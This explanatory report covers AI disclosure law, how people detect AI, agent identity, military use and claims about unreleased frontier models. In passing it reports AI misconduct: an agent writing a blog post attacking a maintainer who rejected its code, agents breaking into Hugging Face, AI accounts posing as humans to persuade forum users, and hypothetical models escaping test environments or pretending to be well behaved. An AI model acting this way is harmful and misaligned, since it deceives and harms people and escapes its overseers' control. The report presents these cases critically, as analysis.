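Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake image, recording or video, must disclose that it is artificial. Organisations must also disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated.

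Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, so software can detect where the content came from. Systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling, according to The Brussels Times (2026). But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page says source code needs no mark, so the rule won't help people find out whether an internal model wrote the code in an app on their phone.

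The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe proper notice. A chatbot can introduce itself as an AI, a voice assistant can say so at the start of a call, and an email from an AI agent can carry a label at the top. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a watermark that only software can read or a vague word like "assistant". The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. For companion apps, health advice and other sensitive uses, the Commission expects repeated reminders. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

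The notice has to convey that the other party is artificial. Under the guidelines, a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) is not enough on its own. The notice doesn't have to name the model, so a company could display "You are interacting with an AI system" whether the system ran on an old model or on one that nobody outside the company had heard of.

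Suppose in March the 2027 developer lets its internal model negotiate by email with a supplier in Belgium. A company that builds an interactive system for its own use can count as a provider, and providers outside the EU fall under the Act if people use the system's output in the Union. The developer would therefore probably have to tell the supplier that an AI was writing, but not that the AI was an unannounced model. If the model got out of its test environment and wrote to the supplier on its own, the developer might not have to tell the supplier anything, because the European Commission says unauthorised use in the Union shouldn't by itself bring a foreign provider under these rules.

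### Who needn't say anything in Europe

Under the guidelines, a customer-service employee who asks an AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it doesn't have to mention the AI, because the customer is dealing with the employee. The mere possibility of human review isn't enough to remove the duty to disclose the AI. However, the customer can't see whether the employee reviewed the draft carefully or barely read it.

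Newspapers get a similar exemption for AI-written articles if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check doesn't count as a review. Someone who posts deepfakes in a purely personal capacity doesn't have to label them either, but the company that provides the tool must still mark the files.

Providers also don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt", such as a coding assistant that only professional programmers use. A provider can't claim the exception by arguing that everybody knows by now that chatbots exist.

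The police are exempt where the law authorises them to use AI in criminal investigations, and the guidelines mention an "AI-undercover agent" as an example. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself as an AI.

National authorities enforce most of these rules and take complaints from anyone, but a person who never suspects that an AI wrote to them has no reason to complain.

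### California and China

California's older bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote, according to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025). People who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law seems to allow a bot to pretend to be human in order to win an argument about religion or make a friend. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025.

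The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship over many conversations, to say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and remind the user at least every three hours. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes bots that only do customer service or help with work, but CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) records that the governor signed a separate law on customer-service chatbots on 28 September 2026.

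China made a similar distinction in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers of services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but the rules do not cover customer service or work assistants. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) says that providers must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. When the rules took effect, the two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas that users had built. Some users had talked to theirs daily for two years and plainly did not need to be told that they were talking to an AI.

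Separate Chinese rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), have required labels on generated content since September 2025. Some labels are visible, and others are hidden in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the service provider's name or code, so it can reveal which company's service made a picture.

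California's AI Transparency Act goes further for pictures, video and sound by requiring large providers to embed the name and version number of the system that made them. The legislature moved the start date to 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). The requirement comes closest to telling the public which model they have encountered, but it doesn't apply to text. It also covers only publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, which excludes any model that a company keeps for its staff.

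| Rule | Do people learn that it is an AI? | Do they learn which model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes, in direct contact, unless it is obvious | No |
| California, bot law | Only if the bot would deceive them to make a sale or sway a vote | No |
| California, companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | No |
| California, AI Transparency Act | From labels on images, video and audio | The system's name and version, in hidden data |
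| China, human-like services | Yes | No |
| China, content labels | Yes, with some exceptions | The provider, in hidden data |

### When an AI helps to decide

Article 50 doesn't cover a bank's scoring system or an employer's program for sorting applications, because applicants don't converse with either. Another article of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. High-risk uses include many in employment, education and border control. Mondaq (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for these uses until 2 December 2027.

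Until then Europeans rely mostly on data protection law. It entitles them to know about significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and to get meaningful information about the logic involved. An organisation can often avoid these duties by having a person make the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

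From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring or lending. The rules apply when the technology replaces human judgement entirely or substantially. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise 300 applications and then reads the ten most promising could argue that she made the decision herself. The other 290 applicants could dispute that, but they might never learn that she used a chatbot.

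### Can people tell without a notice?

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran this test with 284 participants for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human.

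When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges took it, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73 per cent of games. Without the persona, the figure was 36 per cent. For ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23 per cent, which suggests that some judges were close to guessing.

The gap between 73 and 36 per cent matters for ordinary life because people could often recognise the model's default manner, but whoever deployed it could remove that clue with a page of instructions. A conversation longer than five minutes might have exposed more mistakes. However, the judges knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, while somebody answering a stranger's email usually isn't looking for one.

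AI voices are now also hard to tell from human ones. In a study that Nadine Lavan and colleagues published in September 2025, listeners judged AI clones of real people's voices to be human 58 per cent of the time, and human voices to be human 62 per cent of the time. Most people would therefore find it very hard to recognise a cloned voice on the telephone.

Practice helps people recognize AI writing. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by AI, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. But they had whole articles to read. Someone who receives a two-line message has much less text to judge and usually no group of experienced users to consult.

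Software does less well on short texts. Nicolò Pagan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate real social-media posts from imitations by nine openly published models, with an accuracy of roughly 70 to 80 per cent. A classifier that accurate would still be of little use on a forum where people wrote most of the comments. Suppose an AI wrote 50 of 1,000 comments, and the classifier labels 80 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 40 comments by the AI and 190 by people, so more than four in five of the flagged comments would be by people.

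These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier. Models from late 2026 can probably imitate people at least as well when asked to.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without saying that an AI had written them.

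One of the accounts posed as a male rape survivor, another as a counsellor for victims of abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model read a member's earlier posts and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the first model could tailor its argument. The researchers falsely told the model that the members had consented.

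In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their accounts earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. About 18 per cent of the personalised comments earned one, compared with about 17 per cent of the generic ones. The accounts could invent whatever life story suited the debate, so better arguments may not explain all of their success. The researchers also wrote that members never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. Reddit, however, said its own systems had detected many of the accounts.

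The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March, after it was over, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Members were furious. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

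The newer disclosure laws might not have prevented this. The accounts weren't selling anything or seeking votes, so California's bot law wouldn't obviously have applied. The AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, including from the duties in Article 50. The guidelines give the example of researchers testing whether people can tell a human voice from an AI, and say the researchers don't need to disclose the AI to them. Research ethics rules still apply under that exemption, but in Zurich they had failed to stop the experiment. A marketing firm or a foreign government running the same accounts would have had no reason to write to the moderators afterwards.

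### One name, several models

People who knowingly use a chatbot can still be wrong about which model answers them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so excessively that the company reversed the change within days. The product was called GPT-4o throughout. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) gave GPT-4 the same questions about prime numbers in March and June 2023, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Programmers can often choose a fixed, dated version of a model to avoid such changes, but most users of a chat app can't.

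A company can also switch models between messages. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a program called a router sent each request to a faster model or to one that reasoned for longer. The router broke on the first day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The following month, users noticed that ChatGPT was passing some emotional conversations to a model other than the one they had selected. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed this and said that the app would tell users which model was active if they asked.

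AI companies can have good reasons to send a request to a different model from the one the user chose. Anthropic's filters, for example, pass requests for hacking help from Fable 5 to an older model, which is safer than letting the stronger one answer. But the practice means that people can use an unannounced model without choosing it. At least one Codex user had apparently been using GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it.

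Outsiders can sometimes detect that a service is running a different model from the one it advertises. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models. They compared samples of each service's answers with answers from the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 services behaved differently. Some may simply have compressed the model to save money. The test requires a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for a model that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps on its own servers.

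### Agents that send emails and visit websites

Agents create a new difficulty because the person who receives an agent's email never chose to use an AI. The European Commission says that agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will interact with must design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person.

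The guidelines may go further than the law allows. Article 50 covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines cover agents that are merely capable of it. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* describes this as an extension of the Act's literal text, and a provider could challenge it in court. Current products are also far from meeting the guidelines, since most of those in the AI Agent Index had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI.

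A case from February 2026 shows why it matters to know who runs an AI agent. An agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, turned the code down because the task was for human contributors, and the agent then published a blog post attacking his character. Shambaugh knew from the agent's website that it was an AI, but he didn't know who was running it, so he had nobody to ask to take the post down.

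Websites also have trouble telling when a visitor is automated. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same right to shop as the customer.

One technical proposal, called Web Bot Auth, would let an honest agent prove where it comes from:

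1. The company behind the agent creates a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public key.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request that it sends to a website.
3. The website checks the signature with the public key, and can then admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way since 2025. The signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not which model runs it or which customer sent it. The European guidelines suggest that digital identity wallets could store an agent's identity and its authority to act, which would help identify the customer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each running copy of a system, with information such as its history of incidents.

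An agent's owner may have good reasons to object to it identifying itself. A shop could refuse automated customers or charge them more, and a person who sends an agent to look up a medical condition may not want the website to know who they are. Signing schemes also depend on cooperation, and OpenAI's agents would be very unlikely to have signed their requests while breaking into Hugging Face. If most legitimate agents did sign, however, websites could treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion.

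### Military and intelligence work

The AI Act excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 50 doesn't apply to them. In the United States, most federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

Governments and companies have still confirmed that these organisations use frontier models. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. It said that agencies at the highest level were already using them and that only people in classified environments had access. The public therefore learned of these models after agencies had started using them,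 and has not been able to test them since.

News about particular operations has come mostly from journalists. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March the Washington Post reported that Claude, working inside a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped suggest and rank targets in the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces there, confirmed publicly that they used advanced AI tools to sift through data, but didn't name the models. He said that people made the final decisions about what to strike.

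A contract dispute also revealed more than any disclosure rule had. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department argued publicly because the company wouldn't allow its models to do mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders learned which limits the contract contained and that the government wanted to remove them, and they might have learned neither if Anthropic had quietly agreed.

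The people an AI system is used on have the least chance of finding out about it. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its earlier level within months of the 7 October 2023 attack. The military used Microsoft's systems to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own targeting systems. Nobody whose calls were processed this way was notified that AI was being used.

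## Would the public notice and believe an announcement?

Announcing an AI system doesn't guarantee that the public will know about it. Anyone can read the 186-page risk report in which Anthropic disclosed Model 2, but most people will hear of such a report through a headline, if at all, and they may not understand or believe the headline.

### What people have heard, and whom they trust

Most Americans hear about big AI news, at least in outline. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online over the four days to 20 September 2026, about a week after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted slower development and more oversight.

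That figure is probably a little high, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news. It also measures awareness of a policy argument, which someone could have followed all week without learning that Mythos Preview existed.

Far fewer people have the experience to judge news about a particular model. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey from June in which half of American adults said they used chatbots and a quarter used them daily. ChatGPT was used by 44 per cent of adults, Gemini by 24 per cent and Claude by 6 per cent. These figures cover all of a brand's models, so the share of adults who pay for a company's strongest model must be smaller. About 94 per cent of American adults were not using Claude and would have little basis for judging a claim by Anthropic that a new model is a leap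 beyond its last one.

Trust in the companies is low, although pollsters have measured it in different ways. The table draws on The Straits Times, Veleonis' press release *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese news article *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), and TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

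| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults, September 2026 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they haven't |
| co/efficient | 1,566 registered US voters, by text and landline, 2–4 May 2026 | Which of eight companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% none or unsure; Google came first with 10% |
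| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans, published June 2026 | Whether AI companies can govern what they build | 15% trust them to |
| YouGov | British adults, reported October 2026 | Opinion of AI companies | 59% unfavourable |

In the YouGov poll, 76 per cent of people who never used AI had an unfavourable view of the companies, while daily users were slightly more positive than negative. Using AI may make people like the companies more, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

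None of these questions is quite about honesty, and two others show how much the wording matters. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), which Britons were asked in September, is about companies' competence to control their models and keep them from being used to hack confidential data. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), which Americans were asked in November, is about character. Someone who thought a company's leaders were honest but careless would believe their warnings more readily than their reassurances.

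People who distrust a company may still believe it when it volunteers bad news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought that slowing AI development, as the companies were suggesting, would be a good thing, and 73 per cent worried that the companies were doing too little, so at least 28 per cent held both views.

### Can ordinary users see progress?

Some writers argue that everyday use of AI reveals less and less about what the best models can do. Most people ask a chatbot for things it already does well, such as writing a polite email. Much of the recent progress has been in advanced mathematics, programming and hacking, which most people never try. Suppose someone makes 100 requests a month and the old model handles 95 of them well. A perfect successor would improve only five answers, and the user might not notice which. A mathematician, however, could watch the same successor solve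 problems that no earlier model could.

There is some evidence that the public might not notice an announcement. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems on a very hard mathematics test, where earlier models had managed 2 per cent. The next day, readers could still find headlines in major newspapers suggesting that AI progress was slowing.

GPT-6 Astra shows a similar split. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI reported 98 per cent on a test of expert-level mathematics and 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits. But Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did worse than Sol on customer support and on reasoning across long documents. A customer who used Astra for those jobs could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

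That customer and other ordinary users might also have judged Astra accurately. A flat general score could mean that it was a model for specialists and not much more capable overall.

Other improvements are easy to see. On a test of operating a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Anyone who gave both models the same task would notice the difference. People can also learn about specialised abilities without using them. They could understand that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without trying to hack anything with a chatbot themselves.

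The argument is therefore strongest for abilities that people don't see in everyday use or in the news, probably including skill at AI research. People whose free chatbot gave them the wrong train time may also find it hard to believe an announcement that the same company has a model that can do original mathematics.

### The contract that defined general intelligence

If users can't judge a system's power for themselves, somebody else has to. OpenAI and Microsoft once specified in a contract who would make that judgment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

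*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), begins with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI" technology to it. VentureBeat explained that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover that system.

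The charter's definition was a poor test for a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure economic performance without deploying a system in the real world, and points out that the value of many jobs is hard to define. Both problems are worse for a model that only its developer can use.

A 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, replaced the definition with a sum of money. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A sum is more concrete, but someone would still have had to forecast whether the systems could earn it, because the agreement didn't require them to have earned it already.

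On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A good deal depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.
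- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way, and would include models built after AGI.

The research rights covered models intended only for internal deployment or research. A declaration could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to the systems the public was least able to see.

OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so it made sense to bring in a panel of outside experts. But Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, asked who would choose them. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration, so it could not have told anyone about a system that OpenAI had built but not declared.

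In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. This is a good inference, because declaring AGI would no longer change what OpenAI pays.

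### Was GPT-6 Astra general intelligence?

Four months later, an OpenAI executive could call a model AGI without starting a dispute over revenue. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, Brockman said people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI.

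The claim drew attention partly because of a record score on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts a model into small, unfamiliar games, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores because the foundation ran Astra in two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the games. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

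| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI publicised the 99.9 per cent score. Whether that was fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, had dealt with a similar dispute in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's preferred settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. By that standard, Astra's higher score can be a legitimate measure of what it can do when it remembers its own reasoning, as a human player would. Astra's lower score is better for comparing companies, and it was still about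 twice the 30.2 per cent that Claude Opus 5 scored in July.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model his foundation had ever tested but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of closed, rule-bound games can't establish that a model has that ability. Kamradt's refusal to call Astra AGI carries some weight, since his foundation would have gained a lot of attention by announcing that its test had identified the first AGI.

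The evidence was no better under OpenAI's own definition, which is about work. Astra completed 41.4 per cent of the tasks in a test of automating office workflows. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of real workplace tasks, and Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of it.

OpenAI made matters worse by changing its published figures. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, counted five metrics revised after launch. OpenAI changed Astra's reported rate of hallucination (making things up) from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes until a better score appears. One change may have been more innocent. A draft for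 journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, the figure ARC Prize lists for maximum effort, so OpenAI may just have switched to the best result in the table.

Regulators can't easily settle such disputes either. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes time and great expertise. A company can announce its own conclusions about its model on launch day, long before anyone else has finished testing it.

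### Are warnings a kind of advertising?

In October 2026, when asked about people in the industry who say AI might wipe out humanity, Virkkunen said such statements could be part of marketing, according to cash.ch. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. But in August she had described losing control of AI as one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

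The suspicion is reasonable because a warning about a model also advertises its power. A customer who hears that a model can break into a well-defended network may assume that it can also fix a payroll program. Companies can also give early access to people who are likely to confirm that impression. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, thought Astra looked like a real advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts had got an early look and sceptics had not, which he called "a sound marketing strategy".

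Warnings can also hurt a company by attracting regulators, frightening customers and helping anyone who later sues. Employees such as Coxon, who gave up equity to leave Anthropic, had no product to sell. A warning that helps a company's business can still be sincere.

Virkkunen's rule is a useful first check. Anthropic passed it by keeping Mythos Preview off the general market. It is less clear whether OpenAI passed with Astra, which it rated "Critical" for hacking and began releasing two days later, although it reserved the most dangerous abilities for vetted users. But a company can also pass by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff, so the rule is little help in judging internal deployment.

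A better check is to ask how likely the company's behaviour would be if the danger were exaggerated. In Bayes' rule, an outsider updates the odds that a danger is real like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is exaggerated)

Suppose an outsider starts 20 per cent confident that a model is as dangerous as its developer claims. The table uses invented probabilities to show how each kind of evidence, on its own, would change that confidence.

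| Evidence | Chance if real | Chance if exaggerated | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| It gives up months of sales | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| It withholds the model, but may lack the computers to serve it | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Outsiders reproduce the dangerous result | 80% | 4% | 83% |

A warning alone does little to show that a system is powerful, because a company that was exaggerating would probably issue one too. Giving up sales is much more persuasive, unless the company had another reason to hold back. The suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell Mythos Preview therefore makes its decision to withhold the model less convincing. OpenAI's decision to drop the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as promotion, because the company lost a product launch and had to admit that the model might not stay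 within its instructions.

Outside tests can confirm part of a company's claim. OpenAI reported that Astra hallucinated on 4.2 per cent of the company's internal tests, against 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's much harsher test, Astra's rate was 51 per cent, against 92 per cent for Sol. Both sets of results showed a large improvement, but a customer who expected one wrong answer in 25 might get far more.

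Some claims come with results that outsiders can check without access to the model, such as the OpenBSD bug that Anthropic credited to Mythos Preview. OpenAI says Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It says the flaws were reported to V8's maintainers, who can confirm them.

A model's hacking ability is unusually easy to check in this way. Nobody can safely publish instructions for a biological weapon to prove that a model wrote them, and evidence that a model tends to deceive its developer may appear only in internal records. Outsiders warned about those dangers have to rely mainly on what the company has given up and on evaluators who have seen the evidence.

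## Should the public be told of unreleased models, and by what means?

People who think unreleased models can be dangerous disagree about whether companies should have to announce them. Kokotajlo thinks training a very powerful system in secret would be unsafe and unethical. Others want governments to know about such systems but are wary of telling the public, because an announcement also reaches competitors, thieves and hostile states.

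### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo made his argument in the same AI Futures Project essay as his three-to-nine-month estimate. The argument is about AGI, which he defines as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, but current models can still provide evidence on most of his premises.

He first argues that a company could keep AGI secret for some months. AI would do much of the research, so the project would need fewer people than Google's earlier secret projects, such as Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (work on drone footage for the Pentagon). Employees leaked news of both in 2018.

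The evidence since then is mixed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, but that such periods have become shorter. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting as pressures towards openness. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outsiders know particularly little about the systems AI companies use internally. A company could plausibly keep a system secret for a few months if it restricts access to a small team.

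Kokotajlo also expects the owners to want secrecy, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a shutdown. Companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly supports this. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that Model 2 existed, and OpenAI described its pauses. But neither company claimed to have an AGI, and disclosure could improve both companies' reputations for caution.

He thinks the owners would make an exception for the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it and wanted to keep the system from China would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

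Secrecy would then leave a few dozen people to judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo imagines them debating whether a system that seems well behaved might be pretending. He also imagines engineers proposing a redesign that would let them read the system's thoughts, but that would take a lot of time and money and might not work. The physicists of the Manhattan Project could at least calculate whether their first test would ignite the atmosphere, but Kokotajlo expects the AGI project to have "fewer calculations and more speculation".

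"A few dozen" is too low for Anthropic today, since at least 200 of its employees can read the unredacted Risk Report. But METR's experience suggests that a larger group notices more. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee who ran its study of internal models, describes months when only a tiny group at METR could see all the companies' information. Once the companies had finished their redactions and METR could consult more people, many new considerations came up. METR also had to show in advance why each question mattered, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

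The next premise is that secrecy concentrates power. Even if the system did exactly what its owners wanted, they could use it to take over a government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which leaders who fear a trial for reckless decisions ask their AI how to avoid one. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that a company could build up economic and political power without outsiders noticing. This premise is hard to test because it depends on a system much more powerful than any the public has evidence of. Disclosure would also be only a partial remedy because, as Kokotajlo concedes, the same small group would still make the decisions, though more people could criticise them.

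He has changed his mind about the last premise, which concerns rivals. He used to think that openness would cause a race, that a company that cut corners or abused its power might win it, and that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now thinks companies will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that even good people would be tempted to abuse such power. He also used to think of openness mainly as publishing a model's weights and code. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to study them, while the weights stay secure.

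The claim that rivals can't race much harder looks weaker now than when he made it. Several companies have paused or delayed work in 2026, and 1,400 employees of frontier developers have signed a letter saying that the world may need a way to buy time. A company that is holding back can speed up again, and news that a competitor is far ahead would give it a reason to. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal use, others might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research.

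Kokotajlo has a better case that foreign states will find out anyway. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A capable intelligence service could probably do better. However, a spy who learns that a model exists doesn't necessarily get its weights or the method behind it, so secrecy can still protect those.

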